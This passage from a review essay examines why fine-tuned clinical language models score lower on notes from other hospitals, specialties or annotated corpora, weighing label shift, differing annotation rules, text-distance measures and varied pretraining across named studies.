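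In another test, the team replaced the entities in Minnesota's test notes with Mayo entities that never occur in Minnesota's annotated notes. CancerBERT's micro-F1 was 0.616, compared with 0.864 on real Mayo notes, where many entities are familiar. The paper reports a fall of 31 points, but it appears to use the wrong starting score. For every entity type, that score equals the score of a different model, which was refined on Mayo notes and tested at Mayo.

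### Epilepsy notes from specialists and other doctors

In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) tested BERT-type models that they had fine-tuned on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. The models label each patient as seizure-free, still having seizures or unclassifiable, and extract the passages that give the seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure. The test notes included 300 more by epilepsy specialists, 100 by other neurologists and 100 by doctors outside neurology, all from the same health system.

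Agreement with the human labels on seizure freedom was 0.17 lower for notes written by other neurologists than for those written by specialists, and a further 0.12 lower for notes by non-neurologists. To find out why, the team used edit distance and embeddings to measure how similar each test note was to the training notes. They compared the sentence containing the answer separately from the surrounding text.

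Notes that the models classified correctly were more similar to the training notes on three of the four measures, and the link was stronger for the surrounding text. This makes sense, because a cardiologist's note may mention epilepsy briefly and then discuss the heart at length. The surrounding text also became less similar in meaning from specialists to neurologists to non-neurologists, and the scores fell in the same order. For the two extraction tasks, the similarity of the answer sentence mattered more.

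This is the best evidence that differences in text matter, because it concerns individual notes and separates the relevant sentence from the rest. It still doesn't show that the text is the cause. The analysis appears to pool the three groups of authors, so anything else that distinguishes non-specialists' notes could produce the same association. For instance, 35% of non-neurologists' notes were impossible to classify, against 8% of specialists' notes, and the human annotators agreed slightly less on the non-neurologists' notes (a kappa of 0.74 against 0.82).

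The same models lost 0.12 on seizure freedom when tested on 100 specialist notes from the University of Michigan, and almost nothing on the two extraction tasks. Xie and colleagues conclude that the specialty of a note's author matters more than the institution. With 100 notes in each group, the difference between 0.12 and 0.17 on seizure freedom is too small to support this. Some of the Michigan loss may also come from the program that selects a passage for the models, which left out some of the relevant information in 15% of those notes. The extraction results aren't comparable, because at Michigan a reviewer judged the models' output instead of marking the answers beforehand.

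### A higher score that hides a loss

For seizure frequency, the models' F1 was 0.12 higher on non-neurologists' notes than on specialists' notes, but this may not mean they were better at extracting frequencies. Only 7% of the non-neurologists' notes gave a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists'. When a note gives no frequency, the correct output is no answer, and the models identified such notes equally well in all three groups of notes.

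Where an answer existed, the overlap between the extracted and correct text was at least 0.11 lower on non-specialists' notes. That figure combines seizure frequency with date of last seizure, because seven notes would be too few to measure frequency alone.

If a share *q* of notes contains an answer, and the model scores *A* on those notes and *B* on the others, then

overall score = qA + (1 − q)B

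If *B* were 0.95 for both groups, and *A* were 0.55 for specialists and 0.40 for non-neurologists, the overall score would be 0.36 × 0.55 + 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.81 on specialists' notes and 0.07 × 0.40 + 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.91 on non-neurologists' notes. The overall score would rise by about 10 points even though extraction was 15 points worse. If both groups included an answer equally often (36%), the score on non-neurologists' notes would instead fall to 0.75, making the loss visible.

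This is label shift. In the protein example it could have lowered precision without any loss of skill, but here it raised the score despite a loss of skill. Comparing the texts wouldn't have revealed the problem, but reporting *A* and *B* separately does.

### Exam questions that look alike

The strongest evidence against surface distance comes from language models that were not fine-tuned. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) gave four frozen generative models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, medical questions with proposed answers. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations whether each answer was correct. Their results therefore measure how well a probe transfers, and are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned models.

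The probes were trained on MedQA, a set of questions from the American medical licensing exam. Their mean AUC was 0.78 on held-out MedQA questions. It fell by 0.03 when the test covered specialties absent from training, and by about 0.10 when a language model had rewritten the questions as a patient's query, a clinical note or slang. It fell by 0.12 on the medical part of MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. Both are sets of exam questions in the same four-option format as MedQA.

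Within MedQA, distance did predict the order of the falls in AUC. The team measured distance by perplexity, which is higher when a reference language model assigns the text a lower probability. The AUC fell by 0.05 on patients' queries (perplexity 13), 0.08 on slang (52) and 0.14 on clinical notes (62).

Between datasets, this pattern broke down in three ways:

- Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, left the AUC at 0.56.
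- Within MMLU, the probes did worst on professional medicine (0.65), whose long questions look most like MedQA's, and better on short questions about clinical knowledge (0.72).
- Questions that patients had posted on an internet forum were further from MedQA than either exam on every surface measure, yet the probes scored higher on them than on MedMCQA with all four models.

The forum result is the weakest of the three. It covers only 84 questions, the AUC was close to chance on the smallest model (0.54), and the team chose the best layer of each model for this test but not for the exams.

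Mishra and colleagues infer by elimination that the large fall on MedMCQA comes from how its writers constructed the items, probably the wrong answers. Reliance on answer length may also have contributed. A language model had rewritten the MedQA questions and answers used for training and internal testing, and it tended to make the correct answers longer. The original MMLU and MedMCQA items lack this pattern, so a probe that relied on length would lose its advantage on both. When the same language model rewrote MedMCQA's answers as well as its questions, the AUC rose to 0.73.

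### Which measures have predictive value?

Outside medicine, Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 of these measures on 130 pairs of datasets in *Domain Divergences*. The correlation between cosine distance and the fall in score was 0.22 for entity recognition and close to zero for the other two tasks, grammatical tagging and sentiment analysis. Correlations were higher for Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.41 to 0.71) and for a measure based on how easily a classifier can tell which dataset a text came from (0.43 to 0.54). No measure was best for every task, and for entity recognition even the best one explained only a quarter of the variance.

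The distance between two sets of texts may predict transfer loss better than it predicts the gap. Calderon and colleagues found that for fine-tuned sentiment models, Jensen–Shannon divergence had a correlation of 0.73 with transfer loss and 0.43 with the gap. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the two correlations were about equal (0.54 and 0.53). In the other five tasks, divergence had almost no correlation with the gap and at most 0.38 with transfer loss. The gap also depends on how hard the external texts are, and two corpora can use different words without one being harder than the other.

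Measures tied to the task are therefore the most likely to predict the fall in performance. For extraction, these are the similarity of the passages to be extracted and the share of familiar entities. For classifying a whole note, the surrounding text matters more. A single cosine score for two whole corpora predicts the fall poorly, and CancerBERT's results suggest that similar entities don't guarantee a small transfer loss.

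A new hospital cannot use any of these correlations as a formula to predict the fall. In the SciBERT study, an increase of 0.01 in distance went with a fall of about 5 points in AUC for "yes", 8 for "no" and none for "maybe", although the models and sentences were the same. A different encoder would also produce distances on a different scale. Even for "yes", where distance explained 35% of the variance, knowing the distance would reduce the uncertainty about a model's AUC by only about a fifth (√0.65 = 0.81) in the specialties that supplied the data.

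A comparison of texts also can't detect concept shift, because the distances between texts stay the same when the labelling rules differ. A practical obstacle is that most of these measures require access to both sets of notes. Xie and colleagues had to leave the Michigan notes out of their similarity analysis because privacy rules kept them from combining the two hospitals' data.

A hospital group might use distance only to rank its sites, so that it checks the riskiest ones first. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested such rankings on tweets from 15 American cities and reviews of 15 kinds of product. Measures of textual drift ranked the cities and products inconsistently. Language models that predicted which items a classifier would get wrong did better, but rankings were most reliable when the classifier's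 true scores were far apart. To rank sites that differ by only a few points, the group would have to label a sample of notes from each.

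## How much of the fall comes from different annotation rules?

Differences in annotation rules, a form of concept shift, are easiest to study in named entity recognition, where annotators decide what counts as a disease and where its name begins and ends. Most of the evidence comes from research abstracts, because several teams have annotated the diseases, genes and chemicals in them under their own guidelines.

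### One sentence under two sets of rules

Annotation guidelines for the same label, "disease", can differ on whether the name includes modifiers such as "severe". They can also differ on whether to mark symptoms, abbreviations, general words such as "disorder", and disease words inside other names, such as "tumour" in "tumour suppressor gene".

Corpora also differ in how they annotate names that share a word. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (Sänger, Garda and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of annotating "breast and ovarian cancer". Some corpora mark "breast" and "ovarian cancer" as two names, and others mark the whole phrase as one. A third option is to mark "breast cancer" and "ovarian cancer", so that the first name skips the words in between.

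Two sets of annotation rules could be applied to this invented note: "Patient with asthma, severe psoriasis and polycystic kidney disease (PKD) reports fatigue; mother had breast and ovarian cancer and died of the disease." Rules A include modifiers, abbreviations, symptoms and general terms, and treat the two cancers as one name. Rules B exclude all four and treat the cancers as two names.

| Words in the note | Marked under rules A | Marked under rules B |
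|---|---|---|
| asthma | asthma | asthma |
| severe psoriasis | severe psoriasis | psoriasis |
| polycystic kidney disease | polycystic kidney disease | polycystic kidney disease |
| PKD | PKD | nothing |
| fatigue | fatigue | nothing |
| breast and ovarian cancer | breast and ovarian cancer | breast; ovarian cancer |
| the disease | disease | nothing |

A model that follows rules A perfectly marks seven names, while annotators following rules B mark five. The table below shows the model's scores against the rules B annotations. Each name the model marks can match at most one name the annotators marked.

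| Matching | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Relaxed | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Under rules A, the same output would have an F1 of 1.00. The change of rules alone therefore lowers F1 by 67 points with exact matching and 33 with relaxed matching. The drop would be smaller in real notes, because they contain more names like "asthma" that both sets of rules treat the same way.

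Relaxed matching allows for disagreements about boundaries, such as whether to include "severe" in "severe psoriasis", but not for disagreements about what to annotate, such as whether "fatigue" counts. Comparing exact with relaxed scores therefore shows only part of the fall caused by different annotation rules.

### Tools tested on unfamiliar corpora

In a cross-corpus evaluation, researchers train a model on one annotated corpus and test it on another, so the annotation rules usually change along with the texts. Giorgi and Bader (2020), in *Towards reliable named entity recognition in the biomedical domain*, ran this kind of evaluation on a type of neural network that predates the transformer, the design used in BERT and GPT. F1 fell by an average of 31.16%, according to Sänger and colleagues.

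At least some of that fall was not caused by different annotation rules. Giorgi and Bader found that variational dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, improved performance on other corpora by 4.62% on average. A network trained this way still learns its own corpus's annotation rules, so dropout must have improved performance by reducing some other problem.

Sänger and colleagues tested five newer tools that find names and link each one to a database entry, using three corpora that none of the tools had used in training. An answer counted as correct only if the database entry was right and the boundaries differed by at most one character at one end. The best tool, the team's own HunFlair2, averaged an F1 of 0.588 in the preprint and 0.600 in the journal version.

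A change in scoring probably explains the small rise. In MedMentions, the corpus used to test diseases and chemicals, about 45% of the disease mentions had no equivalent in the vocabulary used for scoring. The journal version ignores any answer that exactly matches one of these mentions, so tools no longer lose points for finding them.

The preprint reports differences of up to 46 points from the tools' published scores, and the journal version up to 54. These figures exaggerate the fall because they compare different tasks. For example, PubTator scored 0.77 on chemicals in its published test, where the names were supplied and it only had to link them, and 0.31 in the new test, where it also had to find the names. Its score on genes rose from 0.73 to 0.86 because 96% of the genes in the new corpus are human, compared with 48% in the old one, which makes them easier to link.

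The preprint also reports the tools' scores for finding names alone. Under its relaxed rule, an answer counts as correct if either the answer or the annotated name contains the other.

| Tool | Diseases, found and linked | Diseases, found (strict) | Diseases, found (relaxed) | Genes, found and linked | Genes, found (strict) | Genes, found (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunFlair2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
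| bent | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| BERN2 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| PubTator | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| SciSpacy | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.61 | not supported | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Relaxed matching adds 7 to 12 points for diseases. It adds 41 points for BERN2 on genes, mainly because BERN2 often includes the word "gene" in the name. It marks "AKT-1 gene" where the annotators marked only "AKT-1", which few users would call a failure to recognise the gene.

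An earlier comparison also found large gains from relaxed matching. *HunFlair* (Weber, Sänger and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool's first version and its competitors on corpora that none had trained on. It first reported gains of 8.0 points for SciSpacy and 5.6 for another tool, HUNER, which the *Correction to: HunFlair* (2023) raises to 13.5 and 10.3. The overall ranking of the tools stayed the same.

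Annotation conventions can also differ on which database entry a name should be linked to. BERN2 and bent found species names about as well as the other tools, with F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.65, but scored only 0.14 and 0.10 when they also had to link the names to database entries. The main reason was the mouse, which accounts for half of the species mentions in the test corpus. The annotators linked it to "house mouse", whereas bent chose the mouse genus and BERN2 chose "unspecified mouse". On genes, bent also made a mistake that no convention would explain, linking mentions of the human gene BRCA1 to the capuchin monkey's version.

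The tools also did worse on rare diseases. HunFlair2's F1 for finding and linking diseases drops from 0.58 to 0.38 if every disease counts equally, however often it occurs. A corpus with more rare diseases would therefore lower the tools' scores even if the annotation rules stayed the same.

### Falls without a change of rules

In *We are not ready yet*, Kühnel and Fluck found that six disease recognisers lost an average of 19 points of exact-match F1 when trained on either NCBI-disease or BC5CDR and tested on the other. Scores fell this far even though the team that built BC5CDR had aimed to follow the NCBI-disease guidelines as closely as possible.

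Annotators who follow the same guidelines can still label text differently. When pairs of annotators marked the same NCBI-disease abstracts, their agreement averaged an F1 of 0.88. BioBERT scores 0.87 on that corpus's own test set, so its output matches the final labels about as closely as the annotators' labels matched each other.

Kühnel and Fluck also tested BioBERT on three other corpora. The table shows its results after training on NCBI-disease, alongside those of a local reference model where there was one.

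| Test corpus | Annotation rules | F1 | F1 of local reference | Transfer loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | NCBI-disease rules where possible | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14 |
| miRNA-disease | Its own, with nouns only | 0.76 | 0.80 | 3 |
| BioNLP13-CG | Its own, for cancer-related terms | 0.61 | 0.86 | 25 |
| COVID Disease | NCBI-disease rules | 0.36 | none | unknown |

Different annotation rules do not seem to be the main cause of the fall. The smallest transfer loss was on miRNA-disease, although that corpus has its own simpler guidelines, and the lowest score was on the COVID-19 articles, which follow the NCBI-disease rules. Kühnel and Fluck attribute that low score mainly to new disease names that the models failed to recognise.

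The cancer corpus is where different annotation rules are most likely to have lowered the score. Its annotations cover cancer-related terms, so a model that also marks other diseases will produce false positives. BioBERT's recall there was 0.79, fairly close to the local reference model's 0.86, but its precision was only 0.50, compared with 0.86 for the reference model. With the reference model's precision and its own recall, BioBERT would have had an F1 of 0.82, so false positives account for about 21 of the 25 lost points. Someone would have to read the false positives to find out how many were real diseases that the annotators had left out on purpose.

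An older experiment kept the annotator constant as well as the guidelines. In *The impact of near domain transfer on biomedical named entity recognition* (Collier, Paster and Tran, 2014), one person annotated six types of name in 110 abstracts on autoimmune disease and 80 on cardiovascular disease. The model was a conditional random field, a statistical method that predates modern language models. On the autoimmune abstracts, F1 was 0.70 after training on the same field and 0.51 after training on the other. On the cardiovascular abstracts, the scores were 0.59 and 0.47.

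The transfer losses were 19 and 12 points, or 15.5 on average. BioBERT's average loss between NCBI-disease and BC5CDR was 17 points. The two experiments used very different models and corpora, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a loss of this size can occur without a change in annotation rules.

Vocabulary is a more likely cause in this case. F1 fell by only 4 to 5 points for organisms, where the two fields shared more than half of the words in the names, but by 16 and 23 points for diseases, where they shared roughly a third. However, a word's correct label can change between fields even with one annotator and one set of guidelines. Landi and colleagues explained much of the fall they found on stigmatising language this way.

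### Unfamiliar names and faulty labels

In a Vienna thesis, *Cross-dataset medical entity recognition*, Kopali (2024) tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar names from that of annotation problems. Kopali repeated the comparison between BC5CDR and NCBI-disease with BioBERT and with KeBioLM, an encoder whose pretraining also draws on a medical vocabulary. BioBERT's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.67 when it moved from BC5CDR to NCBI-disease, and from 0.87 to 0.67 in the other direction. KeBioLM's F1 fell slightly less.

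Kopali then removed the test sentences whose disease names did not occur in the training set. For the BioBERT trained on BC5CDR, F1 on NCBI-disease rose from 0.67 to 0.86, so unfamiliar names could explain the entire fall in that direction. But for the BioBERT trained on NCBI-disease, F1 on BC5CDR dropped further, from 0.67 to 0.61. KeBioLM showed the same pattern.

Neither result is reliable, because the two scores in each comparison probably come from different texts. The scores before filtering are identical to those on the test sets, but the sentence counts show that the filtering was done on the separate development sets.

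The filter also removes some names that differ only because the annotation rules differ. If one corpus marks "severe psoriasis" and the other only "psoriasis", the longer name never occurs among the second corpus's training names, so the filter removes it as unfamiliar. A higher score after filtering could therefore mean that the model had trouble with new diseases, new boundaries or both.

Kopali also checked BioBERT's mistakes on the filtered NCBI-disease sentences for annotation errors, and attributed 5 of the 30 mistakes made after training on BC5CDR to faulty labels, and 19 of the 85 made after training on NCBI-disease itself. If those counts were right, faulty labels would be no more common among the cross-corpus mistakes (17%) than among the internal ones (22%), and would explain little of the gap between the two tests.

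The counts are doubtful, because many of the supposed annotation errors look like the model's mistakes. Six of the 19 involve "VHL", which can stand for von Hippel–Lindau disease. But in both examples that Kopali prints, the text refers to the product of the VHL gene, so the annotators were right to leave it unmarked. Another nine involve hyphens. In one of these, the model shortened "non-papillary renal cell carcinomas" to "papillary renal cell carcinomas", which is a different kind of cancer.

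The other four involve the word "tumor", and their labels do seem inconsistent. The annotators marked "tumor" as a disease in one mention of a "tumor suppressor gene" but not in another.

When trained on both training sets together, Kopali's BioBERT scored 0.84 on BC5CDR and 0.87 on NCBI-disease, as high as the models trained on each corpus alone. Kühnel and Fluck's merged model did about equally well. A single model should have struggled to score well on both corpora if the two teams of annotators had often labelled the same phrases differently.

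This conclusion could be wrong if a merged model learned to recognise which corpus a sentence came from and applied that corpus's rules. It could have done so because the BC5CDR abstracts concentrate on the harmful effects of drugs, and the two corpora use noticeably different words. Researchers could check this by giving the model sentences in the style of one corpus that contain phrases the other corpus labels differently.

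### When "related" means different things

Two relation extraction corpora may define the task differently. *Cross-Domain Limitations of Neural Models on Biomedical Relation Classification* (Alimova, Tutubalina and Nikolenko, 2021) used two corpora of abstracts, PHAEDRA and BC5CDR, and two of hospital records, i2b2 and MADE. It reduced all four to the yes-or-no question of whether the text states a relation between two given entities.

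BioBERT's macro-F1 averaged 0.86 when the training and test examples came from the same corpus, and 0.52 across the 12 pairings in which they came from different corpora. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50 if half of the correct answers were "yes".

"Yes" has different meanings across the four corpora. In BC5CDR, it connects a chemical with a disease. In PHAEDRA, it can mean that a patient has a disorder or that two names refer to the same thing. In MADE, it can connect a drug with its dosage.

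The negative examples also differ between corpora. The corpora list only related pairs, so Alimova and colleagues generated the unrelated ones. For three of the corpora they paired entities fewer than 10 tokens apart, but for MADE they allowed up to 1,000 characters between them. A model could therefore learn to recognise unrelated pairs by distance in one corpus and make errors when it applies the same cue to another.

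A change in the type of text explains the fall less well. Alimova and colleagues also built an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. On PHAEDRA's abstracts, it scored 0.63 after training on i2b2's hospital records, but only 0.52 after training on BC5CDR, which also contains abstracts. When trained on one corpus and tested on another, the LSTM averaged 0.54, slightly more than BioBERT, although its average of 0.81 within the same corpus was lower than BioBERT's, and it did worse on each one. BioBERT may have learned each corpus's definition more closely, but it could equally have learned more of each corpus's shortcuts.

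### What share do the rules explain?

None of these studies isolates the share of the fall that comes from annotation rules. To measure it, researchers would need to label the external texts a second time, under the training corpus's rules. If E(local) is the model's score against the original external labels and E(training) is its score on the same texts against the new labels, then

internal − E(local) = [internal − E(training)] + [E(training) − E(local)]

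The second bracket is the part of the fall that comes from the different annotation rules. In the invented note, it would be all 67 points. Relabelling a few hundred sentences would give a rough estimate for a real pair of corpora, if the new annotators could apply the old guidelines consistently.

Until someone does this, the gain from relaxed matching gives a crude estimate of the effect of annotation rules. HunFlair2's strict F1 for finding diseases in MedMentions was 0.62. If its internal score is close to BioBERT's 0.87, it lost about 25 points, and relaxed matching recovers 7 of them. Those 7 points overstate the effect of boundary rules, because some boundary mistakes are real errors that also occur on internal test sets. But they leave out disagreements about symptoms and general terms, so the total effect of the rules could be larger or smaller than 7 points.

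Studies that pooled corpora for training suggest that annotation rules play a larger role. Collier and colleagues describe a study in which combining protein corpora with different guidelines lowered F1 by 12%. In another study, pooling i2b2 notes with Mayo Clinic notes lowered F1 by 12% on the Mayo notes and 4% on the i2b2 notes. When Collier and colleagues pooled their own two sets, which shared an annotator and guidelines, F1 fell by 3 points on one and rose by 1 point on the other.

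They concluded that different definitions and conventions had probably caused most of the loss in the earlier studies. However, those losses arose from mixing conflicting labels during training. Annotation differences may account for a different share of the loss when a model is trained on one consistent set of rules and tested on another.

Attempts to reconcile the rules have had limited success. Collier and colleagues cite a project that merged the protein, DNA and RNA labels of two corpora into one broad category, but training on both corpora did no better than training on one. In another project, relaxing the boundary rule improved scores across corpora.

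On this evidence, annotation rules probably explain less than half of the fall between NCBI-disease and BC5CDR, where the guidelines are similar and one model can learn both. They may explain most of the fall where the corpora define the task differently, as in relation extraction, or where one convention affects half of the answers, as with the mouse.

### Does the cause matter to the user?

A drop in score caused by different annotation rules can still be a problem for the model's users. Suppose a hospital wants to count side effects with a tool trained on a corpus that doesn't label symptoms. The tool will miss every mention of "fatigue". Relabelling the hospital's test notes under the corpus's rules would raise the tool's score, but it would still miss those mentions.

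Other differences don't matter to the user. Someone who only wants to know which diseases a document mentions doesn't need exact boundaries. When Sänger and colleagues counted each disease once per document and ignored its position, F1 for diseases rose by 4 to 16 points. PubTator's score, for example, rose from 0.41 to 0.57. Dropping the word "severe" would be harmless in an index used to find documents by disease, but not in a registry that records how ill patients are.

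A hospital can learn little from a published external score unless the corpus's definitions match the hospital's. Sänger and colleagues conclude that the only reliable way to estimate performance is to annotate a corpus for the intended application, although they acknowledge that this is laborious.

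## Does a more varied pretraining corpus reduce the fall?

The fall may come from pretraining as well as from the labelled data. Most clinical encoders were pretrained on a narrow corpus, often biomedical papers followed by MIMIC notes from a single Boston hospital, while generative models such as LLaMA were pretrained on a large part of the public web. If narrow pretraining causes some of the fall, a model pretrained on a more varied corpus should lose fewer points at a new hospital after the same fine-tuning.

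### How variety could help

During pretraining, a model builds a numerical representation of each term from the words around it. If "atrial fibrillation" appears in textbooks, referral letters, patient forums and the notes of many hospitals, the contexts share little except the condition itself (an irregular pulse, a risk of stroke, blood thinners), so the representation should depend mainly on that. In a corpus drawn only from one hospital's notes, the term may nearly always appear under the same heading or in the same template, and the representation then mixes its meaning with that hospital's style.

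Fine-tuning links labels to these representations. When a doctor elsewhere writes "AF" in a list, a model with varied pretraining should produce a representation close to the one from fine-tuning, and so give the same label. A model with narrow pretraining may produce a rather different one and miss the diagnosis. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make part of this argument in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, a study of French pretraining corpora. They argue that varied contexts around a medical term strengthen what an encoder learns about it.

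A fair test needs two models of the same design and size, pretrained on equal amounts of text and fine-tuned on the same notes. If *v* is the model with the varied corpus and *n* the one with the narrow corpus, the reduction in the generalisation gap is

gap(n) − gap(v) = [external(v) − external(n)] − [internal(v) − internal(n)]

A corpus that raises the internal and external scores by five points each makes a better model but doesn't reduce the fall. If the fall is about the same with either corpus at hospitals absent from both, that would count against the hypothesis. A smaller fall that appeared only when the varied corpus included the external hospital's own notes would also count against it, because the improvement would then come from familiarity with those notes rather than from variety.

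### Is the jargon in the corpus at all?

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked at the first step of the argument. They took 100 abbreviations and other pieces of jargon from MIMIC-IV discharge notes and wrote a short question about each, making a set called MedLingo. They also estimated how many documents in three open pretraining corpora use each term in its clinical sense. The table gives some of their estimates for Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens.

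| Jargon | Meaning | Documents in Dolma | Occurrences in MIMIC-IV discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| ppx | prophylaxis | 594 | 20,231 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| PRN | as needed | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

Models were more accurate on jargon that appeared more often in the corpora, as the hypothesis predicts. But frequent terms usually also appear in more kinds of context, and the study doesn't separate the two, so frequency alone could explain the result.

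Web text covers far more topics and styles than MIMIC, but the counts also show that it contains very little of the shorthand doctors use with each other, so it is not more varied in every respect. A web-trained model may have a robust representation of "glioblastoma" but hardly any representation of "AVSS".

Model size partly makes up for this. Four versions of the original LLaMA, ranging from 7 to 65 billion parameters and pretrained on data from the same sources, scored 0.54, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.71 on MedLingo, in order of size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2024, scored 0.96. These scores are evidence about vocabulary, but they don't measure the generalisation gap, because none of the models was fine-tuned on notes from one hospital and tested at another.

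### LLaMA and BERT on unseen notes

The comparison that best fits the hypothesis is in Hu, Zuo and colleagues' *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024). They annotated 1,588 notes from four sources for medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, along with 16 kinds of modifier, such as severity or dosage. The fine-tuning set had 1,292 notes from UT Physicians in Texas, 96 sample reports from the public collection MTSamples and 25 notes from MIMIC-III. They used 50 notes from the 2010 i2b2 set only for testing.

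The models had two tasks. In named entity recognition, they had to find the problems, tests, drugs and treatments. In relation extraction, they received one of these entities and had to find its modifiers. The encoder was Bio+Clinical BERT for the first task and BiomedBERT for the second, because each had done better on its task in preliminary trials. The table shows exact-match F1 on the Texas notes and the i2b2 notes, with the fall in points.

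| Model | Entities, Texas | Entities, i2b2 | Fall | Relations, Texas | Relations, i2b2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type encoder | 0.921 | 0.798 | 12.3 | 0.898 | 0.703 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.929 | 0.846 | 8.3 | 0.916 | 0.730 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.932 | 0.853 | 7.9 | 0.915 | 0.725 | 19.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.931 | 0.860 | 7.1 | 0.918 | 0.736 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.929 | 0.852 | 7.7 | 0.936 | 0.739 | 19.7 |
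| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.932 | 0.872 | 6.0 | 0.937 | 0.744 | 19.3 |

The encoder's F1 on entities fell twice as far as LLaMA-3-70B's, but all six models lost 18 to 20 points on relations. LLaMA was still better at relations on the i2b2 notes, by about the same margin as on the Texas notes.

A change in the mix of relations may explain part of the shared fall. By the team's counts, about 23% of the relations in the Texas test notes link a problem to a word that denies it, as in "no fever", compared with 8% in the i2b2 notes. If denials are among the easier relations, every model would score lower on i2b2 whatever its pretraining.

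The encoders' pretraining corpora fit the hypothesis badly. BiomedBERT was pretrained only on biomedical papers, the narrowest corpus in the study, yet its fall on relations was no larger than LLaMA's. Bio+Clinical BERT fell further than LLaMA on entities, although its MIMIC-III pretraining notes come from the same hospital as some of the i2b2 notes. LLaMA's main pretraining data gave it no such advantage, so unfamiliarity with the hospital is unlikely to explain the difference.

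The i2b2 notes were also not a fully external test for any of the models, because the fine-tuning set included 25 MIMIC-III notes. Every LLaMA model found entities slightly better in the i2b2 notes than in the MIMIC-III test notes. The fall looks large because it is measured from scores on the Texas notes, the source of over 90% of the fine-tuning documents.

LLaMA-3-70B's lead over the encoder on entities grew as the number of fine-tuning notes from each source shrank:

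- 1.1 points on the Texas notes, with 1,292 fine-tuning notes
- 4.3 points on MTSamples, with 96
- 4.5 points on MIMIC-III, with 25
- 7.4 points on i2b2, with none

LLaMA seems to need fewer labelled examples of a given kind of note. Varied pretraining could explain this, but so could several other differences between the models.

Size is the most obvious other difference between the models. Even the smallest LLaMA has more than 60 times as many parameters as Bio+Clinical BERT. Within LLaMA-2, where the pretraining corpus stays the same, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters reduced the entity fall by 1.2 points.

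The models also differ in how they do the task and how they were fine-tuned. The encoder labels each token, while LLaMA rewrites the sentence with tags around the entities. Fine-tuning ran through the notes 20 times for the encoder and updated its own parameters, but ran through them only twice for LLaMA and updated only a small set of added parameters. Because the notes were mostly Texan, the extra passes gave the encoder more opportunity to fit Texan habits.

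### Japanese case reports and progress notes

*Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems* (2025) made a similar comparison in Japanese. The task was to mark disease names. One corpus had 148 published case reports. The other had 100 progress notes, written by ten physicians who each rewrote the same ten exam-style cases in the style they use at work. Annotators followed the same guidelines for both corpora.

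| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT, F1 | LLaMA-3.1-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Case reports | 0.737 | 0.784 |
| Case reports | Progress notes | 0.598 | 0.698 |
| Progress notes | Progress notes | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| Progress notes | Case reports | 0.555 | 0.672 |

BERT's gap between the two corpora was 14 points in one direction and 24 in the other, compared with 9 and 15 for LLaMA. The model trained in each direction is the local reference for the other, so the transfer losses can also be calculated. These were about 20 and 18 points for BERT and 12 and 11 for LLaMA, so LLaMA's advantage doesn't depend on which corpus is harder.

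The falls measured on progress notes are probably somewhat too large for both models. Each case appears in ten notes, and the paper describes an 80:20 split of the samples without saying whether all the notes on a case were kept on the same side. If they weren't, the local reference models had already trained on the diseases in their test notes, which would raise the scores that the falls are measured against.

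All ten physicians wrote up the same cases, so the study could also compare writing styles while the content stayed nearly constant. LLaMA's scores varied little between physicians, while BERT's dropped sharply on some physicians' notes. Both models' scores varied more between cases than between physicians. These results fit the hypothesis that varied pretraining protects more against changes in style than against unfamiliar diseases.

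However, both models were pretrained on general text rather than a medical corpus, so the comparison is not between hospital notes and web text. The paper suggests that LLaMA's wider exposure to language helped, but it also attributes some of the benefit to the way LLaMA writes tags into the sentence. The models also differ in size and number of training passes (two for LLaMA, ten for BERT), as did those in the Texas study.

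A broad pretraining corpus isn't enough by itself. GPT-4o, with one annotated example and no fine-tuning, had a gap of only 3.5 points between case reports and progress notes. But its F1 on the progress notes was 0.50, ten points below the BERT model whose score had fallen by 14. Its pretraining hadn't taught it what these annotators count as a disease name.

### Messages from people with HIV

The models in both of those studies differed greatly in size. Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, compared general and clinical models of equal size. The models read single sentences and identified which of seven kinds of problem, if any, might stop a person from taking HIV medication. These problems included side effects, money and stigma.

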